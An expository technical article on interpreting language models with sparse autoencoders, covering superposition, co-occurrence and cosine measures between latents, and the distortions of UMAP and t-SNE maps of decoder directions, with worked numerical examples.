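# What co-occurrence and low-dimensional maps of sparse features reveal about a model's concepts

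## What a sparse autoencoder learns and how relations between its latents are measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network passes every token through a stack of layers, and after each layer the token's state is a vector of numbers called the activation. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and several thousand in larger models. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these networks compute, and they would like to read concepts from the activation, such as that a passage is in French or that it names a month. Reading the numbers one at a time is not always enough. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests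 and Korean text.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for getting past this difficulty. It is a second, much smaller network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Its units, called latents, often respond to something a person can recognise. Researchers have studied which of these thousands of latents fire on the same text, which point in similar directions, and what shapes they form when plotted in two dimensions. They have found neighbourhoods of related latents, circles for the days and months, curves, and hierarchies. It is harder to tell how much such a pattern reveals about the model's concepts, because the training text, the model, the autoencoder and the plotting method can each produce one.

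### Concepts as directions

The case for sparse autoencoders rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it this way: a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and several concepts at once as the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. In symbols,

$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_m w_m,$$

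where $x$ is the activation, $w_i$ the direction of concept $i$ and $f_i$ its strength. The strengths may depend on the text in very non-linear ways. Only the step from strengths to activation is a plain sum.

Researchers disagree about how many of a network's concepts are represented as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which networks represent every concept they use as a direction, from a weak version, on which they represent only some concepts this way. Known counterexamples count against the strong version. For example, several language models place the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that it doesn't cover the concept in the counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore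 want every claim tied to one model, one place in that model, one concept and one dataset. The choice of concept alone can determine whether researchers find a linear representation. They give the example of a small network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. A linear classifier on its activations told black discs from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but told "my" discs from "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy.

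A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network represents concepts as directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of the others. Interference does less harm when concepts are rare, because they seldom occur together.

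Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, bounded the number of dimensions a model needs to store $m$ concepts when at most $k$ are present at once. If a linear readout must recover each concept, about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice, and they proved a lower bound close to that. With non-linear decoding, about $k \log(m/k)$ are enough. They also showed that the concepts' directions need not be nearly perpendicular. Suppose a network stores their example concepts, "cat" and "happy", along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are only 37 degrees apart. The readout vectors (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) still recover both concepts exactly, because each is perpendicular to the other concept's direction.

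### The autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder trains on activations collected from a finished model. Its encoder computes a value for every latent: it takes the dot product of the activation with that latent's encoder vector, adds a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The decoder multiplies each value by the latent's decoder direction and adds up the results:

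$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b.$$

Here $z$ holds the values of the latents, $b$ is a fixed offset, $c$ holds the biases, and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the decoder directions, which together make up the dictionary. Many papers call the latents "features", a word that others keep for the concepts themselves. Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

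the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty that charges $\lambda$ for every unit of firing.

An example with two-number activations, no offset and three latents shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The decoder directions are $d_1$ = (1, 0), $d_2$ = (0, 1) and $d_3$ = (0.6, 0.8), the encoder vectors are the same, and the biases are −4, −4 and −0.04. For the activation (3.2, 3.9), the encoder computes −0.8 for $d_1$, −0.1 for $d_2$ and 1.92 + 3.12 − 0.04 = 5 for $d_3$. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5, so the loss is 0.55. If the encoder instead activated only $d_1$ and $d_2$, at 3.2 and 3.9, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the penalty would bring the loss to 0.71.

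Suppose the model in this example has two concepts, along $d_1$ and $d_2$, that often occur together in roughly this proportion. The loss is then lower if the dictionary has a separate latent for the combination, pointing between them. A map of the dictionary would show three related neighbours, even though the model has only two concepts and their directions are perpendicular.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so that training minimises only the reconstruction error. One of their reasons was that the penalty shrinks all values. In the example, the best-fitting value for $d_3$ is 5.04, but the value that minimises the loss with the penalty is 4.99. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. The largest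 autoencoder in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work had 131,072 latents, for a layer of 512 neurons.

A sparse autoencoder can have a low reconstruction loss without having learned a meaningful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent at every point in the space, but would be of no interest. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or features are a convenient "post-hoc description", though finding similar latents in different models inclined them towards the first view.

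### Where latents point and when they fire

Two latents can have similar decoder directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the example above, $d_3$ has a cosine of 0.6 with $d_1$ and 0.8 with $d_2$. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In 768 dimensions their cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a cosine of 0.3 is far higher than random directions would typically give.

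Two latents can also be similar in when they fire. Measuring this requires deciding what counts as firing and over what stretch of text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) counts any value above zero. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) requires a value above 1 and checks whether both latents fire anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Latents co-activate when they fire on the same token and co-occur when they fire in the same block. Block length matters a good deal, because a latent that fires at random on one token in 370 appears in half of all 256-token blocks. The two relations can also overlap. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports pairs that co-occur in documents mostly because they fire on the same token or on consecutive ones.

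Once those choices are made, a table of four counts describes how a pair of latents co-occurs. For example, if latents A and B each fire in 100 of 10,000 blocks of text and fire together in 50, the table records 50 blocks with both, 50 with only A, 50 with only B, and 9,850 with neither.

| | B fires | B silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A fires** | $n_{11}$ = 50 | $n_{10}$ = 50 |
| **A silent** | $n_{01}$ = 50 | $n_{00}$ = 9,850 |

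Jaccard similarity is the number of blocks with both latents divided by the number with at least one:

$$J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}} = \frac{50}{150} \approx 0.33.$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two yes-or-no variables. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the totals of each latent and $N$ for the number of blocks,

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}} = \frac{490{,}000}{990{,}000} \approx 0.49.$$

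Pointwise mutual information compares the observed rate of joint firing with the rate that independence would give:

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \ln\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)P(B)} = \ln\frac{0.005}{0.01 \times 0.01} = \ln 50 \approx 3.9.$$

The measures part ways when the frequencies change.

| Blocks with A, with B (of 10,000) | With both | Jaccard | Phi | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 3.9 |
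| 5,000, 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 7.8 |
| 10, 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.3 |

If two latents each fire in half of all blocks and are independent, they will fire together in about a quarter of them, and their phi and mutual information will be about zero. Jaccard similarity ignores the blocks where neither latent fires, so it gives this pair the same score as the strongly associated pair. Frequent latents are common enough for this to matter. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found many latents that fire very often and concluded that these often carry real information, such as position in the text.

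Mutual information has the opposite weakness. A single coincidence between two latents that fire twice each scores 7.8, double the value for fifty coincidences. Normalised mutual information, which divides by $-\ln P(A,B)$ and has a maximum of 1, narrows the gap to 0.85 versus 0.74. In the last row, A never fires without B, as one might expect if A represents a specific concept and B a general one. Phi is only 0.09 because B fires so often without A, whereas the larger of the two conditional probabilities would be 1. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also tried that score, but so many pairs scored high that it was hard to choose a good threshold.

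Most pairs of latents are almost uncorrelated. In the baseline autoencoder of *MetaSAEs* (2026), the mean absolute phi was about 0.0023 across roughly 209 million pairs, so the worked example's phi of 0.49 is more than 200 times the mean.

Latents with similar decoder directions often fire on similar inputs, but the two measures can differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares the latents of two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87 per cent of the variance in how similarly the latents fired. However, those pairs are largely near-copies of one latent in two dictionaries. For different latents in the same dictionary, the relation can disappear. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) learns a group of directions for each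 labelled concept in images. Directions in the same group fired together more often than directions in different groups, but their average cosine was −0.056, slightly below the 0.000 between groups. When two directions can always appear together, making them perpendicular lets them cover more of the variety within the concept.

### Principal component analysis

To see many latents or activations at once, researchers project them onto a plane. The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the mean from the points and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Of all projections onto a plane, the one onto the first two directions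 preserves the most variance. If twelve evenly spaced points form a ring in a space of 768 dimensions and vary in no other way, two equal eigenvalues hold all the variance and the plot shows the ring undistorted. PCA is linear, so unlike the non-linear methods UMAP and t-SNE, it cannot bend or tear the cloud of points. Points that are far apart in the full space can still overlap in the plot, and the share of variance that the two plotted components capture shows how much the plot preserves.

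### Four possible origins of a pattern

The latents for the twelve months might form a ring in such a plot. Li and colleagues found structure in a dictionary at several scales, but wrote that they had not explained why that structure forms. There are four possible explanations for this kind of pattern, and more than one can be true at once.

The ring may come from the statistics of the text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months co-occur depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them, and derived a circle from this. Testing this explanation requires either computing the geometry from word counts, without a language model, or changing the text and retraining the model.

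A relation between latents may belong to the model's own representation, in which case it should be visible in the raw activations, before an autoencoder processes them. Even then, the model may not use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A classifier can show that the activations contain the month, but only a causal intervention, which alters the activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted, can show that the model relies on that information.

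A pattern can come from both the text and the model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words present in stretches of Wikipedia, and the networks arranged the words' directions according to which words occur together. So a ring in the word counts doesn't show that the model lacks one, and a ring in the model may reflect only those counts rather than any further knowledge of the calendar.

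The dictionary objective can also explain relations between latents, as the latent for a frequent combination showed. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates a related effect in toy models with known concepts. When too many or too few latents fired per input, they mixed correlated concepts, and the absolute cosines between decoder directions were higher than at the correct number. The autoencoder's architecture also affects which concepts it can capture well. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that such a boundary can separate, whereas TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions.

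Retraining the autoencoder with another random seed, size or sparsity tests for this origin. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the average match between runs worsened as the number of latents grew. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scores the match separately by the cosine of decoder directions and by the correlation of the latents' values, which is sensible because the two can differ.

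That leaves the similarity measure or the projection. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that cosine and PCA depend on a choice of geometry which the linear representation hypothesis does not supply. Elhage and colleagues had noted that one can multiply word embeddings by an invertible matrix, undo the change in the next layer's weights, and obtain an identical model. Take the matrix that sends $(u, v)$ to $(u+v, v)$. It turns the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71. If one transforms the autoencoder to match, every latent keeps the values it had, so phi, Jaccard similarity and mutual information do not move. (A newly trained autoencoder might still come out differently, since the squared error does depend on the coordinates.)

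Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained set of weights is a fact about that network, but they add that anyone who claims more must show the same geometry across seeds and training runs. Two easier checks are to repeat the analysis with another measure and to run it on a null model, a comparison built to lack the structure. Li and colleagues did both. They tried five measures of co-occurrence, and they replaced the decoder directions with random ones.

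## Anthropic's two-dimensional maps of latents

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew two maps of latents, because a list of several thousand gives little idea of how they relate to one another. Each point is a latent, and latents with similar decoder directions should end up close together. The team had trained dictionaries of several sizes on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind today's language models. One map combines the dictionaries with 512 and 4,096 latents (4,608 points), and the other adds a dictionary with 16,384 (20,992 points).

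The positions come from UMAP, a non-linear method designed to keep near neighbours close together. Its only input was the decoder directions, each a list of 512 numbers, which it compared by cosine similarity. The input did not include which latents fire together or what they respond to, so if neighbouring points have related meanings, that relation must already be present in the directions.

Neighbouring latents often had related meanings. The maps had tight groups for Arabic script, for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits), and for many other specific contexts. Because dictionaries of different sizes share a map, readers can compare how they cover the same region. The smallest dictionary has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on all base64 text. The middle one has three: one fires more on letters, another fires more on digits, and the third fires on strings that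 decode to readable text. The largest has many more. Bricken and colleagues called this pattern feature splitting. They conjectured that the model has an ideal set of very specific features, many of them packed close together, and that a dictionary too small for all of them learns coarser features that cover about the same territory.

To separate the trained network's contribution from that of the text, Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. Many of this dictionary's latents each fired on one particular token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. A map of these latents would have been a natural null model, but neither published map includes them.

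### The neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from halfway through the model. Many latents in the two larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

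The best-known neighbourhood surrounds a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the largest dictionary. Close to it are latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County are further out, and beyond them come tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye in Scotland. Anthropic's summary for the public adds the Golden State Warriors, a local basketball team, and *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in the city. The region fills up as the dictionary grows:

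| Dictionary | Dead latents | Latents from splitting "San Francisco" | Earthquake latents nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 | none |
| 4 million | 35% | 2 | a group |
| 34 million | 65% | 11 | a group |

The earthquake group is not a case of splitting, since no latent in that part of the smallest dictionary seemed related to it.

The map around a latent for immunology has an area for weakened immune systems, which leads into specific diseases in one direction and into antibodies and vaccines in another. Latents for legal and social immunity form a separate group at the edge. The map around a latent for inner conflict has no such clean divisions, but latents about balancing trade-offs are near those about opposing principles and farther from those about guilt and reluctance. Templeton and colleagues concluded that distance between decoder directions corresponds "roughly" to relatedness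 between concepts. This conclusion does not depend on UMAP, because they measured closeness by cosine similarity in the full space, but they described the areas in the immunology map from the two-dimensional UMAP picture.

### How UMAP and t-SNE place the points

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced the method in *UMAP* (2018). It begins by finding the $k$ nearest neighbours of every point. Bricken and colleagues set $k$ to 15. It then gives the link from point $i$ to each neighbour $j$ a weight between 0 and 1:

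$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two points, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ is a scale that UMAP sets for each point so that the point's weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1, however far away it is.

If $k$ = 4, the weights must add up to 2. With distance defined as 1 minus the cosine, a latent might have neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which are cosines of 0.9 to 0.6. Its weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Another latent might have neighbours at 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87, which are cosines of 0.16 to 0.13, about what is expected for the nearest neighbours among 4,608 random directions in 512 dimensions. The gaps between these distances are a tenth as large, so UMAP makes the latent's scale a tenth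 as large too, and the weights are again 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. After this step, only the pattern of links distinguishes a latent with close neighbours from one with only distant neighbours, for example whether a latent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other.

The weight from $i$ to $j$ can differ from the weight from $j$ to $i$, so UMAP combines them as $w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}$. For example, weights of 0.54 and 0.30 combine to 0.68.

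UMAP then lays out this network of links in the plane, usually starting from positions computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network. It goes through the links repeatedly and pulls linked points together, more strongly or more often for larger weights. Each time, it also pushes one of the two points away from a few others picked at random. The moves get smaller until the layout settles. The min-dist setting determines how tightly the points can pack, but the number of neighbours, $k$, matters more. A small $k$ tends to break the network into many separate pieces, while a large $k$ averages out fine detail.

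In Bricken and colleagues' larger map, at most 0.14 per cent of the 220 million pairs of latents can have a link. For pairs without a link, the distance on the page depends on the starting positions, the repulsion and any chains of links between them.

t-SNE is an older method built on the same idea. For each point, it turns distances into probabilities of being a neighbour, using a bell curve whose width adapts to the point's surroundings. It defines similar probabilities for the points in the plane and moves them until the two sets match as closely as possible. Its main setting, perplexity, acts roughly as the number of neighbours.

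### Gaps and crowding on the page

Two groups can look well separated on a t-SNE map when they are barely separated in the full space, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change t-SNE's output. For example, points in two large groups might be 1 apart within a group and 2 apart across groups, giving squared distances of 1 and 4. Adding 100 makes these 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20, and the groups hardly differ from a uniform cloud. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters and has a maximum of 1, falls from 0.5 to about 0.015, while the t-SNE map stays the same.

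Bergam and colleagues also proved that when points are all almost equally far apart, tiny changes to the distances between them can produce any picture that t-SNE is able to draw. If most pairs of decoder directions in a dictionary are close to perpendicular, as superposition implies, then most pairs are almost equally far apart. UMAP was also extremely unstable when they ran it on the same data. The changes that produced these pictures were deliberate, however, and an ordinary dataset might behave better. UMAP also gave similar pictures for real cell data and for a version with almost no separation between clusters, although the clusters moved around. Earlier theorems guarantee that t-SNE displays clusters that are compact and far enough apart, but without further information, a viewer can't infer from the plot that the clusters were like that.

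t-SNE also hides isolated points. In a sample of 5,050 bank customers, of whom 50 had committed fraud, it mixed the fraudsters in with everyone else, whereas PCA kept most of them apart. A latent at the edge of a group on a t-SNE map may thus have little to do with that group.

Crowding is no easier to interpret than gaps, since both methods adapt their scale to each point's surroundings. The number of latents in a region also depends on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept is more likely to have its own latent the more often it appears in the text. The chance passed one half at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. How crowded a region is may therefore reflect how common its topic is. In the largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them. Someone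 who couldn't find the other boroughs on the map might wrongly conclude that the model had no concept of them.

### The dispute in single-cell genomics

Biologists have tested UMAP and t-SNE more thoroughly than interpretability researchers have. They use these methods to look for cell types in measurements of the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared such maps with the data behind them. They found each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the map and in the full space. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets was consistently above 0.7, so at most about 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same. When they ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings in the map and the full space had a correlation of at most 0.4. Groups of cells that were all close together in the full space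 looked as spread out on the map as groups that were all far apart. In one dataset, changing the number-of-neighbours setting from 5 to 50 made whole populations of cells seem present in only one of two experimental conditions.

To show how little the shapes in these maps mean, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. This layout preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

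Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected to the way Chari and Pachter had scored it. Both scores measured how well a map preserved distances, and plain PCA did best on them even though its plots mixed the cell types together. Lause and colleagues instead used each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map to predict its type. The predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time with UMAP and t-SNE, and less than 62 per cent of the time with PCA and the elephant. Under 40 per cent of these neighbours were the same as in the full space for every method, but they were mostly cells of the right type. Biologists had derived the cell types by clustering, which could have made the comparison circular, so Lause and colleagues repeated it on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

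They also found that cell types were much better separated on the maps than in the full space. They suggest that distances in so many dimensions are unreliable and perhaps not worth preserving. Bergam and colleagues' theorem supports a less favourable reading, that the method would exaggerate the separation in any case. The two readings are compatible, and Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring a constant added to all distances can filter out noise.

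Neither side argues that distances on the map are reliable. Lause and colleagues recommend the maps only for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the original data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, a more recent paper, still lists exaggerated differences between clusters, lost variation in density and trajectories that don't exist in the data among the known problems.

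The cell results suggest that a point's neighbours on a map of latents are probably from the right general area but are often not its true nearest neighbours. This is easy to check by computing the cosine between the latents' decoder directions. Conclusions about the sizes of islands or the distances between them need separate evidence.

### Clustering the decoder directions

If a dictionary consists of separate groups, a clustering algorithm should find them without a map. One such algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups points that lie in denser regions than their surroundings and labels the rest as noise. Bricken and colleagues used it to sort the latents on their smaller map, but first they reduced the decoder directions from 512 dimensions to ten with a separate UMAP. Because the clusters and the map both depend on UMAP's links, the clusters don't independently confirm the groups on the map. Chari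 and Pachter make a similar objection to software for single-cell data that uses one network of neighbours for both clustering and plotting.

A later attempt left this step out and ran HDBSCAN directly on the decoder directions, with distances based on cosine similarity. It used public dictionaries for GPT-2 small and for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In every layer of Gemma-2-2B, HDBSCAN labelled more than 90 per cent of the latents as noise. In GPT-2 small, it assigned at most about 35 per cent to clusters, in a single layer. UMAP was then used to plot the clustered latents, although the write-up elsewhere describes UMAP as a preprocessing step, so the order is not certain. The resulting maps show plenty of structure but omit most of the latents in each dictionary.

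Some of the clusters were easy to interpret. One in GPT-2 small had 17 latents for compass directions, and another had eight for the days of the week and "yesterday". The latents labeled as noise may still be meaningful and have relatives. When nearly all distances are similar, a latent's relatives may be only slightly closer than everything else, so HDBSCAN finds no dense region there. Still, the result is evidence against the whole dictionary being divided into separate clusters, even though a UMAP can make it look that way.

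### Structured maps and the superposition hypothesis

Bricken and colleagues changed their view of superposition partly because of these groups. In the simplest picture from the earlier toy models, directions repel one another and spread out evenly. The latents of the one-layer model clumped together instead, which persuaded the researchers that the picture was "missing something crucial".

Jake Mendel, an interpretability researcher, developed this into a general argument that superposition does not explain everything important about a layer's activations. If it did, it would be enough to describe the layer by listing its features, saying when each is active, and adding that their directions are almost perpendicular and otherwise random. Giving the same features new random directions would then produce an equally good layer, but a UMAP of those directions would show no structure. Actual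 maps show a lot of structure, so Mendel concludes that the description omits something important, namely where each direction lies. Publishing the decoder matrix would not fill the gap, because nobody understands what the matrix contains.

The premise about random directions is too strong if it is only about shapes. Chari and Pachter point out that equidistant points can show illusory structure even in a simple linear projection, and Bergam and colleagues' experiments show how unstable UMAP is on such data. Judging the islands and filaments on a map would require comparing it with a map of the same number of random directions, drawn with the same settings. The match between position and meaning is much better evidence than the shapes. UMAP is given the features' directions but not their meanings, so it cannot place Alcatraz beside the Golden Gate Bridge unless their directions are related,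 and the cosine similarities confirm that they are.

A dictionary can contain related neighbours even when the model's own directions are perpendicular, as the earlier example of a latent for a frequent combination showed. The latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio could be neighbours for this reason, if one combines "San Francisco" with "prison" and the other combines it with "park". Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility for their many latents that each respond to "the" in one subject, such as physics. They still believed that the model itself makes the combination to some extent, because this allows sharper predictions about the next word than adding up two separate effects. The same doubt applies to feature splitting, which Mendel also cites as evidence of structure, because eleven variants of one latent will form a tight group on a map whether or not the model distinguishes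 eleven concepts.

One of several researchers who replied to Mendel had helped find the circles for days and months in language models, which Mendel also uses as evidence. That project examined about 2,000 clusters of latents from Mistral 7B, a mid-sized open model, and only the days and months looked clearly interesting. Striking shapes may therefore be rare, although the method could also have missed some. Another reply was that hierarchical clustering easily finds a tree-like organisation in dictionaries, which could describe the large-scale structure even if it does not account for circles.

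The most searching reply concerned correlations. Mendel had allowed that a more sophisticated account might specify the correlations between features and leave the rest random. If this means the cosines between all pairs of directions, the concession undermines the whole argument, because those cosines determine everything about the arrangement except its orientation. But a dictionary of 4,096 latents has over 8 million such cosines, and a table of that size explains hardly more than the decoder matrix does. The commenter who made this reply proposed a narrower version of the superposition hypothesis, in which only the total interference with a feature matters, regardless of which other features cause it. The groups of related latents are strong evidence against that version.

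"Correlation" can also mean that features tend to be active together in the text. Correlation in this sense could explain why the groups exist, since features can occur together without having similar directions. Bricken and colleagues considered this explanation but suspected that similar effects on the model's output were more important. For example, their base64 latents for letters and for digits promote almost the same next tokens, except that the digit latent promotes further digits much less. This is because the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, would have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

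## Why related words cluster in a small autoencoder

Related latents in a language model might form groups because they co-occur in the text or because they have similar effects on the output, and these explanations are hard to separate. Prieto and colleagues studied a much simpler network, an autoencoder that compresses lists of words and then restores them. Its middle layer is smaller than its input, and it is trained without a sparsity penalty, so it is not a sparse autoencoder. It does not predict the next token, yet related words still ended up with similar directions.

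### Directions that spread apart

This result is at odds with the simplest toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which directions spread out. Those networks take a list of concept values $f$, most of them zero, and multiply it by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter list. They then use the same matrix, transposed, to restore the original:

$$\hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of concept $i$, and $b$ holds one bias per concept. Training minimises the squared difference between $f$ and $\hat{f}$. If only one concept is present at a time, at full strength, and all concepts matter equally, the errors add up to

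$$\sum_i \left(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2.$$

The first sum is small when every direction has a length of about 1. The second is the error from interference. Because of the ReLU, only positive interference adds to this error, so directions that point away from each other add none. When the concepts were independent, the directions in the trained networks formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues compared this to the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another spread out on a sphere.

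Such arrangements work only if the concepts rarely occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of three directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. The network can perfectly restore any one concept that occurs alone, but when all three are equally present, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

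Elhage and colleagues also tested correlated concepts, and even these did not usually cluster. One network had ten dimensions for two sets of ten concepts, and the concepts in each set were always present or absent together. The network made the directions within each set nearly perpendicular, so the overlap was between directions from different sets. Correlated concepts had neighbouring directions only when the network had no room to make them perpendicular. When space was tighter still, or the concepts were more common, each correlated pair, $a$ and $b$, merged into the single direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$.

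In these experiments, correlated concepts appeared together but at unrelated strengths, so each carried a good deal of information of its own. In text, by contrast, thousands of words have overlapping correlations, and a fairly small number of principal components can account for much of the variation in which words appear.

### Two words that share a dimension

Prieto and colleagues split the restored value of each word into a contribution from the word itself and a contribution from all the others:

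$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\|w_i\|^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big).$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose two words always appear together and the network has a single dimension for them. If both have a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, then whenever they appear, each word's output receives ½ from its own input and ½ from the other's. The total is 1, the correct value. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

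The table compares these weights with three alternatives, for a network without biases. The middle columns give the expected squared error per passage.

| Weights of the two words | Always together, in 1% of passages | Independent, each in 1% | Independent, each in 90% | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1.62 | 2 |
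| $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 1 |

When two words are rare and independent, opposite weights are the best use of one dimension and fail only when both words appear, which happens in one passage in 10,000. When two words always appear together, opposite weights fail every time, whereas equal weights are exact and need only half the squared weight that two separate dimensions would. If one of the words appears alone, however, equal weights wrongly give both a value of ½.

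Equal weights are also the best one-dimensional option for two independent words that each appear in 90 per cent of passages, because both are usually present. Shi and colleagues cite a similar calculation for Elhage and colleagues' model. Two aligned directions therefore do not prove that the concepts are correlated.

Constructive interference also works for larger groups. If the presence of the words varies in only $m$ independent ways, a linear network with $m$ dimensions can reconstruct every word perfectly. The interference on word $i$ is then $(1 - \|w_i\|^2) f_i$, where $f_i$ is measured from its average. For twelve words evenly spaced around a ring in two dimensions, $\|w_i\|^2$ is 2/12, so one sixth of each word's reconstructed value comes from its own signal and five sixths from the other words.

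Real text fits this description only approximately. Variation that does not fit into $m$ dimensions causes errors, including positive values for absent words. A negative bias followed by ReLU can set many of these values to zero, so a network can use constructive interference while filtering out much of the harmful interference.

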